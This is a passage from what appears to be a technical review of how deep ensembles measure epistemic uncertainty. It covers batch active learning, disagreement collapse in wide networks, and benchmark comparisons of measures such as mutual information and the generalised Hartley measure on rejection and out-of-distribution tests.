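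The double counting matters in active learning, where annotators usually label a batch of examples before anyone retrains the model. Scoring examples separately and picking the highest can fill a batch with near-copies of one informative example. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits by putting three slightly noisy copies of each image in the training set. When they chose images in batches of ten, picking those with the highest MI did worse than picking at random.

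To fix this, they build the batch one image at a time, always adding the image that raises the joint MI most. This guarantees at least 63% of the joint MI of the best possible batch. On ordinary MNIST, the method needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy and 200 to reach 95%, while the top-ten rule needed 120 and 250. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) uses the same joint score to choose batches under a limited budget.

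The number of label combinations grows quickly, reaching 10,000 for four images of digits. Kirsch and colleagues therefore computed the joint entropy exactly for about the first four images in a batch and estimated it by random sampling after that. Their models came from *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs one network several times with random units switched off, and each run had to keep the same units off for all the images. For a deep ensemble, the equivalent is to store each member's predictions separately, because joint MI can't be computed later from only the averages and the scores.

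Small ensembles limit this method. The ceiling of $\log_2 M$ applies to joint MI too, so with five members the labels of a whole batch can provide at most 2.32 bits of information about which member is correct. Once a few labels would be enough to single out one member, further examples add nothing to the joint MI, even if a real network would learn a lot from them.

Joint MI also doesn't rule out near-duplicate points in a batch. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) found that the method of Kirsch and colleagues still picked similar points where the labels were noisy, and attributes this to a failure to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. But the repetition may have a more innocent explanation, since noise makes a second label less redundant. If two members predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a second label for the same kind of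 input gives 40% as much information as the first. If they predict 0.6 and 0.4, it gives 96% as much, because one noisy label reveals so little about which member is right. Labelling similar points is then reasonable if the members are the only candidate models, though a user who doubts this may still prefer more varied points.

The last row of the earlier table also matters outside active learning. If the first class is "this borrower defaults" and the bank survives one default but not two, its risk of failing is 41% in one ensemble and 25% in the other. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proves that a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions, not just accurate predictions for single inputs. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) found that some popular Bayesian methods made good predictions for single inputs but poor joint predictions,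 and that the quality of the joint predictions drove performance in decision tasks.

With many input features, two random inputs are rarely closely related, so joint tests on random inputs become uninformative. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) therefore builds its tests around random pairs of inputs. Ensembles can in principle make good joint predictions, but Osband, Wen and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive for large models in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). They add a small extra network to a conventional one and report better results than with ensembles of hundreds of networks.

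### What the seeds capture

The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds, but epistemic uncertainty is supposed to come from limited data. Jain and Bates offer the most developed argument that variation between seeds can stand in for the effect of limited data. Their argument has a theoretical part about mutual information and an experimental part about seeds.

The theory starts from the Bayesian MI between a label and a model's parameters. For a training set of $n$ examples, they prove that

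$$\mathrm{MI} \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p(k)},$$

in nats, where $p(k)$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the variance that the fitted probability would have if one could draw the training data again and again. This variance comes from the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely one example pins down the parameters. The formula has the same form as the approximation for members that nearly agree, with variance across datasets in place of variance across members.

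In the simplest case, a coin tossed $n$ times, the estimated probability of heads has variance $p(1-p)/n$, and the two terms of the sum add up to 1. MI is therefore about $1/(2n)$ nats whatever the coin's bias, or 0.005 nats after 100 tosses. Doubling the data halves MI, as it should for a measure of reducible uncertainty.

The formula contains a variance across datasets, which resampling can estimate. Jain and Bates give every training example a random weight, refit the model, repeat this many times and apply the MI formula to the resulting predictions. This is a form of the *bootstrap*, a standard way to imitate fresh samples of data. They use continuous weights so that every network trains on every example, unlike in bagging. They prove that the ratio of the bootstrap estimate to the Bayesian MI approaches 1 as the dataset grows.

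For a neural network, each refit also involves a new seed. To separate the two influences, Jain and Bates train several networks with different seeds on each reweighted dataset and split the estimate:

$$\mathrm{MI}_{\text{all networks}} = \mathrm{MI}_{\text{between the datasets' averages}} + \text{mean } \mathrm{MI}_{\text{within a dataset}}.$$

The first term is the effect of the data and the second is the effect of the seeds. An ordinary deep ensemble estimates only the second, using the original dataset. The experiment takes a lot of compute, because ten seeds and ten reweighted datasets, plus an ordinary ensemble for comparison, require training 110 networks.

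| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Ensemble MI relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble MI with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The first two numeric columns are slopes of lines fitted through the origin. Ensemble MI closely tracks the seed part, which is larger than the data part in all four tasks, even before correcting the data part for the small number of seeds. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is asymptotically correct.

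This conclusion depends on assumptions that deep networks don't satisfy. The theorems require a correctly specified model, in which some parameter setting gives exactly the true probabilities. They also require that different parameters give different predictions, but swapping two hidden units changes a network's parameters without changing its predictions. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks, and that the link to Bayesian inference may be weaker when data are scarce.

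The paper's illustration compares the bootstrap with exact Bayesian inference for logistic regression, and the two agree closely. But logistic regression normally has a single best fit, which training reaches from any starting point, so an ensemble that varied only the seeds would have an MI of zero everywhere, even with 20 training examples. The theorems apply to models whose seeds contribute no variation, while in the experiments seeds account for most of the variation between retrained deep networks. The experiments don't establish that this variation matches the Bayesian MI.

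### When all members make the same mistake

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that all common methods of this kind are incomplete, and list five sources of epistemic uncertainty. The last column applies their analysis to a deep ensemble.

| Source | What it means | Does it appear in the spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No network of this design matches the truth. | No |
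| Estimation bias | Limited data and regularisation pull all the networks in the same wrong direction. | No |
| Data uncertainty | Another sample of training data would have produced other networks. | No |
| Procedural uncertainty | Another seed would have produced another network. | Yes |
| Distributional uncertainty | New inputs come from a different source than the training data. | Only where it makes the members differ |

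Jiménez and colleagues consider approximation error minor for deep networks, for the same reason as Hüllermeier and Waegeman, but they think estimation bias deserves more attention. This bias is unavoidable with finite data, and no measure of spread can detect it, because that would require knowing the truth.

One experiment used a one-dimensional regression problem in which the true curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is simple but very noisy on the right. The members of a deep ensemble missed the oscillations on the left in much the same way, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low where the prediction was wrong. The error was counted as aleatoric uncertainty because each network modeled the deviations from its predicted curve as noise.

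The same happens in classification. Suppose the true probability of a class is 0.99, but regularisation keeps every member's prediction at 0.70. MI and GH are zero, and the members' mean entropy is 0.88 bits, although the true entropy is 0.08 bits. A user who trusts the split would conclude that the outcome is mostly random and that more data wouldn't help. Shared data can cause similar errors. If the doctors who labelled a set of scans habitually called borderline tumours harmless, every member will learn to do the same, and the members will agree on the wrong label.

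Jiménez and colleagues also checked how much of the variance an ensemble captures. They generated 20 datasets from the same source and trained networks with ten seeds on each. The variance across all these networks was larger than the epistemic estimate of a ten-member ensemble trained on one dataset. Ensembles that resample their training data also gave estimates that were too low. This is compatible with Jain and Bates's results, since seeds can account for most of the variance and still miss a good deal of it. The problem is artificial but very simple, and a real regression dataset gave the same pattern.

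They advise users to check for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and to treat epistemic scores as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. The first recommendation is sound, but the second fits a single network better than an ensemble's average. The score measures the variance due to seeds, and averaging over many seeds removes that variance from the prediction that the user deploys. If half of the members predict 0.4, the other half predict 0.6 and the truth is 0.5, the average is exactly right despite a positive score. The score is then neither a lower nor an upper bound on the error of the average.

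### Why larger networks disagree less

Kirsch found that disagreement can shrink without any gain in knowledge. The clearest case is an *ensemble of ensembles*, in which each member is the average of several networks. As the number of networks in each member grows, the members all approach the average over all seeds, so the MI between them approaches zero. Kirsch calls this *epistemic uncertainty collapse*.

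Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared them in groups, ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on photographs of house numbers became concentrated near zero and slightly worse at distinguishing these photographs from familiar ones. Part of the drop occurred because there were also fewer groups to compare. For label-wise variance, the combined effect of group size and number can be calculated exactly. If 24 networks form $S$ groups of equal size, the expected variance between the groups is $(S-1)/24$ of its limit for infinitely many single networks, which is 96% for 24 groups and 4% for two. In a toy regression problem with four training points, Kirsch kept the number of groups at ten and varied only their size, from 1 to 64 networks. The disagreement between groups still collapsed as they grew, even far from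 the training data.

The missing disagreement is between networks in the same group. The formula that Jain and Bates use to separate data from seeds applies here with groups in place of datasets, so the total MI over all 24 networks doesn't depend on how they are grouped. Anyone who combines several ensembles should therefore compute MI from the individual networks.

The more worrying result concerns ordinary ensembles of wide networks, which have no visible groups to separate. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST digits and widened both hidden layers by factors of up to 128. He measured MI on digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images that none of the networks had seen.

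| Width | Mean MI on digits, relative to narrowest | Mean MI on clothing, relative to narrowest | Accuracy on digits | Chance that a clothing image has a higher MI than a digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 82.4% |
| ×4 | 59% | 84% | 98.6% | 84.0% |
| ×8 | 46% | 71% | 98.5% | 84.2% |
| ×32 | 28% | 48% | 98.7% | 84.7% |
| ×128 | 24% | 48% | 98.5% | 84.8% |

The wide networks' MI on clothing was less than half that of the narrow ones, although the extra width surely gave them no more information about clothing. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) argues that a more flexible model should have more epistemic uncertainty, because more functions fit the same data. By that argument, the wide networks should have had the higher MI. In Jiménez and colleagues' terms, width reduced procedural uncertainty, and there is no reason to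 think it reduced the other four kinds equally.

The collapse did not harm ranking here. MI fell even faster on digits than on clothing, so the separation between the two improved slightly. But absolute MI values can't be compared across network sizes. A threshold set with narrow networks would let through many more unfamiliar images if it were kept for wide ones. Ranking may also get worse in other cases. Kirsch cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 became significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they grew.

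Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network acts as an implicit ensemble, averaging over many internal parts as an explicit ensemble averages over its members. To support this, he took one wide MNIST network and learned ten masks, each of which kept only some of its weights. The ten sub-networks had nearly as high an MI as a real ensemble of ten networks of that width. But the procedure favored masks that differed from each other, so it may have created some of this disagreement rather than uncovered it. Kirsch acknowledges that the result doesn't prove the explanation.

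He also argues from the theory of infinitely wide networks that all seeds lead to the same function, but this is not true in general. In this limit, training follows the same rule for every seed, but the network's function before training is still random. With standard starting weights, some of that randomness remains after training at inputs far from the data. Disagreement may therefore shrink as width grows but not disappear.

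### An ensemble or one larger network

In an older challenge to the scores, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether disagreement contains any information that a single network's uncertainty doesn't. They trained ensembles of five networks, using ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They then compared the disagreement on familiar images with the disagreement on *shifted* ones, which show the same classes but come from another source or have added blur or noise.

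Label-wise variance was higher on the shifted images, as expected, but so was the average uncertainty of the individual members. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was almost identical, differing by a few percentage points at most. MI gave the same result. If disagreement between members has the same distribution in both groups once average member uncertainty is known, it adds no information about which group an image belongs to. The average member uncertainty, supposedly the aleatoric part, would then detect the shift just as well alone.

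They then asked what the variance does measure. The *Brier score* is the squared distance between a prediction and the correct answer, written as a vector with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. Whatever the correct label is, the label-wise variance equals the members' mean Brier score minus the Brier score of their average prediction. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed.) For example, if two members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their mean score is 0.82 and the score of their average is 0.50, whichever class is correct, so the label-wise variance is 0.32. The variance therefore measures how much averaging improves the score, but not how wrong the average still is.

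A larger network helped on much the same images as an ensemble did. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had nearly the same overall Brier score. For each image, they measured how much each alternative improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. Part of this correlation arises because both improvements are measured against the same network. However, other comparisons with a shared baseline, such as one between two equally good ensembles, gave similar correlations, so the larger network resembled the ensemble about as closely as another ensemble would.

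These results are evidence against treating the spread as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but the shifted images all belonged to classes that the networks knew. The spread could add more when the classes are new, such as when a classifier of animals and vehicles is shown house numbers. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a classifier, since training one network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still rated deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty.

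Abe and colleagues also advise against treating ensemble members as true samples from a posterior, because in a case where exact Bayesian inference is possible, the variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs even at equal noise. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) takes nearly the opposite position, that ensembles average exactly over a posterior whose prior they have learned from the data. Both can be right. Averaging can be exact under a learned prior, but that prior was itself fitted to the data, and there is little reason to expect its spread to be wide where data are missing.

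### Training members to differ for other reasons

If seeds are too narrow a source of disagreement, one can add another during training. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains each member under a different assumption about how far future data may depart from the training data. *Distributionally robust optimisation* trains a model for the worst case within a range of possible data distributions. Here the range contains every reweighting of the training examples in which no weight exceeds $1/\delta$, for a chosen $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The worst case puts all the weight on the fraction $\delta$ of examples with the highest loss.

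In practice, each member learns only from the hardest fraction $\delta$ of examples in each batch, with $\delta$ evenly spaced across members, by default from 0.5 to 1. With five members and batches of 128, the first member learns from the 64 hardest examples, and the last learns from all 128, like a member of an ordinary ensemble. The method, called CreDRO, then forms the interval set from the members' predictions and uses the entropy difference as its score.

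With 20 members trained on CIFAR-10, CreDRO was the best of the methods compared on all five sets of unfamiliar images. However, it changes both the training and the measure. The results for CIFAR-100 images, which show other classes of object, make it possible to separate the two. The numbers are the chance that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one:

| | Mutual information | Entropy difference |
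|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| Robust training | 91.6% | 92.5% |

The new training and the new measure each add about one percentage point. This is decent evidence that the training helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by making members disagree about possible shifts. Narrowing the range of $\delta$ from 0.5–1 to 0.9–1 meant that all members trained almost normally, yet the results with five members barely changed (91.4% in both cases on CIFAR-100 images). If the gain came from the assumed shifts, much smaller shifts should have produced a smaller gain. According to the paper, though, varying $\delta$ across members makes the choice of its lowest value unimportant.

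Better classification is another possible cause. CreDRO's average prediction was right for 96.4% of familiar images, compared with 95.7% for the ordinary ensemble, and Abe and colleagues' results suggest that better classifiers often appear to measure uncertainty better. But focusing on hard examples also seems to matter. With 10% of the training labels scrambled, CreDRO distinguished house numbers from familiar images 92.2% of the time, compared with 88.7% for a variant that emphasised randomly chosen examples.

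In the most relevant test, the networks trained on tissue images from three hospitals with one make of scanner and were tested on images from two other hospitals with different scanners. When the classifiers abstained on the images with the highest uncertainty scores, CreDRO was the most accurate on the rest, ahead of an ordinary ensemble and an earlier credal method. The change in hospitals and scanners is a real shift of the kind CreDRO is meant to anticipate, but the result comes from only one dataset.

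This kind of disagreement means something different from disagreement between seeds. Suppose the first class is correct for 90% of examples and no feature helps to predict which ones. With unlimited data, a member with $\delta = 1$ learns to predict 0.9. A member with $\delta = 0.5$ gives the rarer class twice its natural weight and learns to predict 0.8. GH for the two is 0.1 bits, and more data from the same source won't reduce it. The score is defensible as a statement about future data that may differ from the past, but a user can't read it as the uncertainty that more training data would remove.

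## Checking a measure on rejection and out-of-distribution tests

Nobody can observe an input's true epistemic uncertainty, so researchers check whether a measure's scores help with a task whose outcome they can observe, mostly selective prediction or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A measure can do well on either task for reasons that have little to do with epistemic uncertainty.

### The rejection test

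The test needs inputs with known labels and has four steps:

1. Compute the ensemble's answer and its uncertainty score for every input.
2. Sort the inputs by score.
3. For a rejection rate $r$, drop the share $r$ of inputs with the highest scores and compute the accuracy on the rest.
4. Repeat this for rejection rates from 0 to almost 1, and plot accuracy against $r$.

The plot is the *accuracy–rejection curve*, and the area under it is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. If a score has nothing to do with errors, the curve is flat at the classifier's ordinary accuracy $a$, and so the area is $a$. A perfect score would rank every error above every correct answer. Accuracy would then rise as $a/(1-r)$ until no errors were left and stay at 1, for an area of

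$$a\,(1-\ln a).$$

For a classifier that is right 93% of the time, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 0.93 with random rejection and 0.9975 with perfect rejection. Reasonable uncertainty measures all give areas in the upper part of this narrow range. The area also rises with the classifier's accuracy, so a comparison of measures is fair only if it applies them all to the same predictions.

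### The out-of-distribution test

This test needs no class labels, but it needs a second dataset:

1. Mix test inputs of the familiar kind with inputs from the other dataset.
2. Compute the score of every input with the same ensemble.
3. Pick a threshold and flag every input that scores above it. Record the share of unfamiliar inputs above the threshold (the true positive rate) and the share of familiar inputs above it (the false positive rate).
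4. Move the threshold from the highest score down to the lowest, and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

The plot is the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The area under it, or *AUROC*, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 50%. For example, if three familiar images score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30 and three unfamiliar ones score 0.04, 0.20 and 0.40, the unfamiliar image scores higher in six of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is 67%.

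AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so switching from bits to nats doesn't change it. For the same reason, a high AUROC is no evidence that the scores are the right size, or that a threshold will still work with another ensemble. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Someone who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs should also report how many unfamiliar inputs are detected at the threshold that gives that rate.

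### Baselines that ignore the spread

Both tests should include the entropy of the averaged prediction and its highest class probability, with a low probability counting as uncertain. Neither score uses the spread of the members' predictions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the highest class probability, though one of the simplest scores, still tends to be among the best for OOD detection.

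In the rejection test, this baseline should be hard to beat even in principle. If only accuracy counts, the model should decline the inputs it is most likely to get wrong, and the ensemble's own estimate of that chance is one minus the highest class probability. It doesn't matter whether the error would come from noise or from ignorance. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, similarly conclude that an uncertainty measure built from a loss function should ideally use the task's own loss for selective prediction. An epistemic score is at a disadvantage because it leaves out errors due to noise. Rejecting by total uncertainty, as the *probly* benchmark of Hofman and colleagues does, therefore seems right. On ImageNet, the successful methods included both weighted and credal ones, which suggests that the choice between the two matters less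 for this task than how one builds the ensemble.

For OOD detection, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, report mutual information (MI) and total entropy for the same five-member ensembles. The networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar images were house numbers or corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives AUROC:

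| Network design and unfamiliar images | Ensemble's MI | Entropy of ensemble's average | Entropy of a single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, house numbers | 90.0% | 91.5% | 89.4% |
| VGG16, corrupted images | 93.2% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-50, house numbers | 89.5% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-50, corrupted images | 87.8% | 94.1% | 93.2% |

Total entropy beat MI every time, and in three of the four rows even a single network's entropy beat the MI of five networks. The members' mean entropy is usually subtracted so that a detector doesn't flag familiar but ambiguous images. CIFAR-10 consists mostly of clear photographs, so the subtraction had little to correct. It also removed a useful signal, since mean entropy rises on unfamiliar images too, as Abe and colleagues had found.

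The same paper reports the area under the *precision–recall curve*, where precision is the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar. This area depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the test. The standard test sets have 26,032 house numbers and 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so random scores would get about 72%. Monte Carlo dropout with VGG16 got 74.7%, but its AUROC was 51.4%, barely above the 50% expected from random scores.

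### Six measures on the same predictions

The 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough test of these measures so far. They treated the probability vectors for each input as equally weighted points to calculate MI, label-wise variance and the Wasserstein distance. They treated the same vectors as an interval set to calculate the generalised Hartley measure (GH), maximum mean imprecision (MMI) and the entropy difference. The classifier's predictions were identical throughout, so differences between the results can come only from the uncertainty scores.

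They repeated this with six kinds of model, training each ten times per dataset. Deep ensembles had five members. Three cheaper variants, which share weights or computation among members, had four. Two approximate Bayesian methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, each supplied ten predictions. The datasets had two to ten classes, and there were eight OOD tests and six rejection tests. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six kinds of model:

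| Training images, then unfamiliar images | GH | Wasserstein | MMI | Entropy difference | MI | Label-wise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 83.0% | 81.7% | 80.4% | 78.0% | 76.6% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-10, clothing | 88.0% | 87.3% | 86.3% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 84.7% |
| Ships, ships from other sources | 88.6% | 88.2% | 87.7% | 85.2% | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| Ships, corrupted ships | 85.6% | 85.1% | 84.6% | 79.3% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
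| Clothing, house numbers | 94.1% | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.2% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Clothing, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 91.3% | 90.9% | 93.1% | 90.7% | 89.4% |
| House numbers, clothing | 97.4% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 97.7% | 96.3% |

GH came first in seven of the eight tests. The entropy difference came first in the other, where networks were trained on clothing and tested on CIFAR-10, but it came last on both sets of unfamiliar ships. GH's lead over MI ranged from 6.5 points in the first row to 0.4 points for networks trained on house numbers. For deep ensembles alone, GH scored 84.5% in the first row and MI scored 78.2%. Each score varied by only about one point between runs, so GH's advantage is real and fairly large, at least on this pair of datasets.

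GH and MMI both start from the same interval set, but only GH rises with the number of classes in dispute. GH's lead of 2.7 points over MMI in the first row therefore suggests that ensemble members disagree about more classes when shown a house number than when shown a difficult animal, and that this helps to tell the two apart.

Hofman and colleagues (2025) confirmed MI as the best measure for OOD detection among measures derived from loss functions. The apparent conflict with the table above arises because the table includes GH and the Wasserstein distance, which are not derived from loss functions. Label-wise variance is derived from squared error, and MI beat it in six of the eight rows.

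The measures scored almost the same on the rejection tests. On CIFAR-10, the area was 0.9823 for the Wasserstein distance, 0.9822 for GH, 0.9807 for MI and 0.9764 for the entropy difference. If the classifiers were right on about 93% of the images, switching from MI to the Wasserstein distance closed about a tenth of the gap to a perfect ranking. But the order was quite stable. The Wasserstein distance was first or tied for first in all six rejection tests, MI was always fifth, and the entropy difference was always last.

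The comparison lacks a baseline that ignores the spread, such as total entropy. In the distillation paper, total entropy beat MI by 1.5 to 6.3 points, about as much as GH beat MI here. GH may measure ignorance better than MI, or it may just behave more like total entropy. Scoring the same predictions by total entropy would take one line of code and would do much to show which explanation is right.

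The results also cover only a narrow range of ensembles. No dataset had more than ten classes, because computing GH involves $2^K$ sets of classes. No model gave more than ten predictions per input, so the tests don't show how the ranking changes as credal sets keep growing. All the credal scores used interval sets, which with ten classes can be much larger than the convex hull, so GH may not work as well on the hull.

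### What a count of wins leaves out

Wang and colleagues summarise their results as *net wins*. For each kind of model and each pair of measures, they compare the ten runs with a one-sided *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which ranks the ten differences by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. A significant result at the 5% level gives the winner +1 and the loser −1. With five opponents and six kinds of model, the highest possible total is 30. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, GH scored 30 and MI scored −25.

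A net win means that a difference was consistent, but it may be small. If all ten differences have the same sign, the p-value is 1/1024 regardless of their size. Because the measures score the same predictions, even tiny differences tend to be consistent. In the CIFAR-10 rejection test with deep ensembles, the Wasserstein distance had an area of 0.9845 and GH had 0.9843. The Wasserstein distance received a full point for this difference, the same as GH received for an AUROC six percentage points higher than MI's on house numbers.

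The count also depends on which measures are compared. With two classes, as in the tissue images, GH and MMI are equal, so any measure that beats one beats both and gets two wins. (The main results table lists 10 net wins over the other credal measures for GH on the shifted tissue images and 2 for MMI, which is impossible for identical scores. The appendix correctly lists 6 for each.) Some wins are also due to chance, because each kind of model goes through 30 one-sided tests per benchmark, and one or two would be significant even if all six measures were equally good.

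Net wins are still useful for checking that a difference isn't a fluke of one training run. But a user deciding whether GH is worth its computing time needs to know the size of the difference, which is close to zero for rejection.

### Rejection tests on tabular data

In an earlier experiment, Hüllermeier and colleagues trained random forests of 100 decision trees on nine well-known two-class datasets, with 70% of the data for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the accuracy–rejection curves over 100 random splits. They formed the credal set from the lowest and highest probabilities among the trees. Most of the scores worked well, whether they were meant to measure aleatoric, epistemic or total uncertainty, but the entropy difference and the highest entropy minus GH were visibly worse.

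Both failures follow from the formulas. The entropy difference is low when all the trees' probabilities are close to 50/50, so a classifier that rejects by this score keeps many of its worst predictions. Once the interval of the trees' probabilities contains 0.5, the highest entropy minus GH falls as the trees disagree more, so a classifier that rejects by this score keeps the inputs on which they disagree most.

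Hüllermeier and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that measures with better mathematical properties also do better in practice. The lowest entropy in the credal set did well too, even though it isn't monotone. A simpler explanation is that any score that is high when the prediction is near 50/50 does well on the rejection test, because that is where the errors are.

González-García and colleagues repeated the test on the 59 tabular datasets of their timing comparison and five with more classes. They used the convex hull of the forests' predictions and averaged over ten random splits. Besides the area, they report the share of steps along the curve at which accuracy doesn't fall. These are the averages for the 59 datasets with at most ten classes:

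| Score | Intended meaning | Area under the curve | Steps without a fall | Time per test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | Aleatoric | 89.2% | 77.6% | 0.001 s |
| Highest entropy | Total | 88.4% | 73.0% | 9.3 s |
| GH | Epistemic | 87.1% | 65.9% | 8.7 s |
| Half the diameter | Epistemic | 86.8% | 64.6% | 0.004 s |
| Highest entropy minus GH | Aleatoric | 83.8% | 52.4% | 18.1 s |
| Entropy difference | Epistemic | 79.5% | 46.7% | 9.3 s |

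The same two scores came last. Random rejection should raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it, so the entropy difference, with a share of 46.7%, did no better than chance by this criterion. Half the diameter came within 0.3 points of GH with a tiny fraction of the computation. The results were close partly because many of these datasets have two classes, in which case the two scores always rank inputs identically. On the five datasets with more than ten classes, GH was too slow to compute, and half the diameter scored 89.8%, compared with 84.5% for the entropy difference.

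The best rejection score in the table was the lowest entropy, an aleatoric measure that ignores disagreement between forests unless all of them are unsure. A good result on this test therefore shows that a score predicts errors, not that it measures epistemic uncertainty, since many errors on tabular data come from noise.

### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argue that using OOD detection to test epistemic uncertainty confuses two questions, although it looks like the better test because this uncertainty should be higher for inputs unlike the training data. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels to assign, whereas a detector must decide whether the input comes from another source. Label uncertainty can be high for a familiar but ambiguous input, and low for an unfamiliar input with the features that separate the known classes. A network trained only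 to tell trucks from cars need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both, and may label it a truck with high confidence.

They demonstrate the problem with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It learned no features that separate cats from dogs, and a score based on distances between its internal features detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. In their view, neither ensembles nor other ways of representing epistemic uncertainty can fix this. This is plausible here because every ensemble member would train on the same three classes and represent a dog as more similar to a cat than to a truck.

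Calling the whole practice "the wrong question" is too strong, given that GH reached 98% for networks trained on house numbers. Unfamiliarity and uncertain labels are often linked, though loosely. But the argument seems right as a criticism of the *test*. If all members agree that the dog is a cat, a low spread correctly reflects their agreement, and it makes little sense to mark the measure down for it.

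The definition of epistemic uncertainty also causes a problem. An image of a house number has no true probabilities of being a frog or a lorry, so no uncertainty score can be right or wrong about them. Corrupted images and images from a new hospital avoid this problem because the training labels still apply, but they raise a different one.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that whether an input counts as OOD depends only on the task and the training data, not on the model under test. If a network classifies slightly blurred images accurately, its high confidence on them is justified, but that confidence lowers its AUROC if the test counts those images as OOD.

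The rejection test avoids this penalty on shifted images with known labels, because it depends on which predictions are wrong, not on where the images came from. Wang and colleagues ran it on tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners were not represented in the training data. The Wasserstein distance had an area of 0.9683, GH 0.9680 and MI 0.9637. The order was the same as on in-distribution images, and the gaps were again small.

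Test sets can also contain mistakes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. An AUROC well below 50% is a good reason to check the data before concluding that the measure is poor.

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, propose a different kind of test, which compares the credal set with the correct label directly. Their criterion, where lower is better, is

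$$\mathcal{E} = d + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{NS}.$$

Here $d$ is the KL divergence from the correct label to the nearest corner of the credal set, NS is a Hartley-type measure of the set's size, and the user chooses the weight $\lambda$. A larger set is more likely to come close to the correct label but is penalized for its size. The choice of $\lambda$ can decide which prediction scores better. With ten classes, a set that contains every probability vector has $d = 0$ and NS = 2.30 nats, while a single prediction that gives the right class 0.5 has $d = 0.69$ and NS = 0. The set, which expresses total ignorance, therefore scores better whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.30. The method also sets negative masses to zero, which can inflate the size of a hull.

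### Language models and very large label sets

A language model is also a classifier, because at each position in a text it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement in 72 comparisons of public models and 35 settings of small character-level models they trained themselves. In some ensembles, the members differed only in their seeds. In others, such as pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, they also differed in training data and procedure. The public models were run on web text from August 2026, which reduced the risk that their training data included it.

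The main score is the ensemble members' average loss minus the loss of a pooled prediction, which averages the members' log probabilities. Multiplying the score by M/(M − 1) corrects for the ensemble size, M, and doubles the score of a two-member ensemble. Disagreement fell as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a tenfold increase in parameters reduces disagreement by about 17% to 37%. Mutual information showed similar trends.

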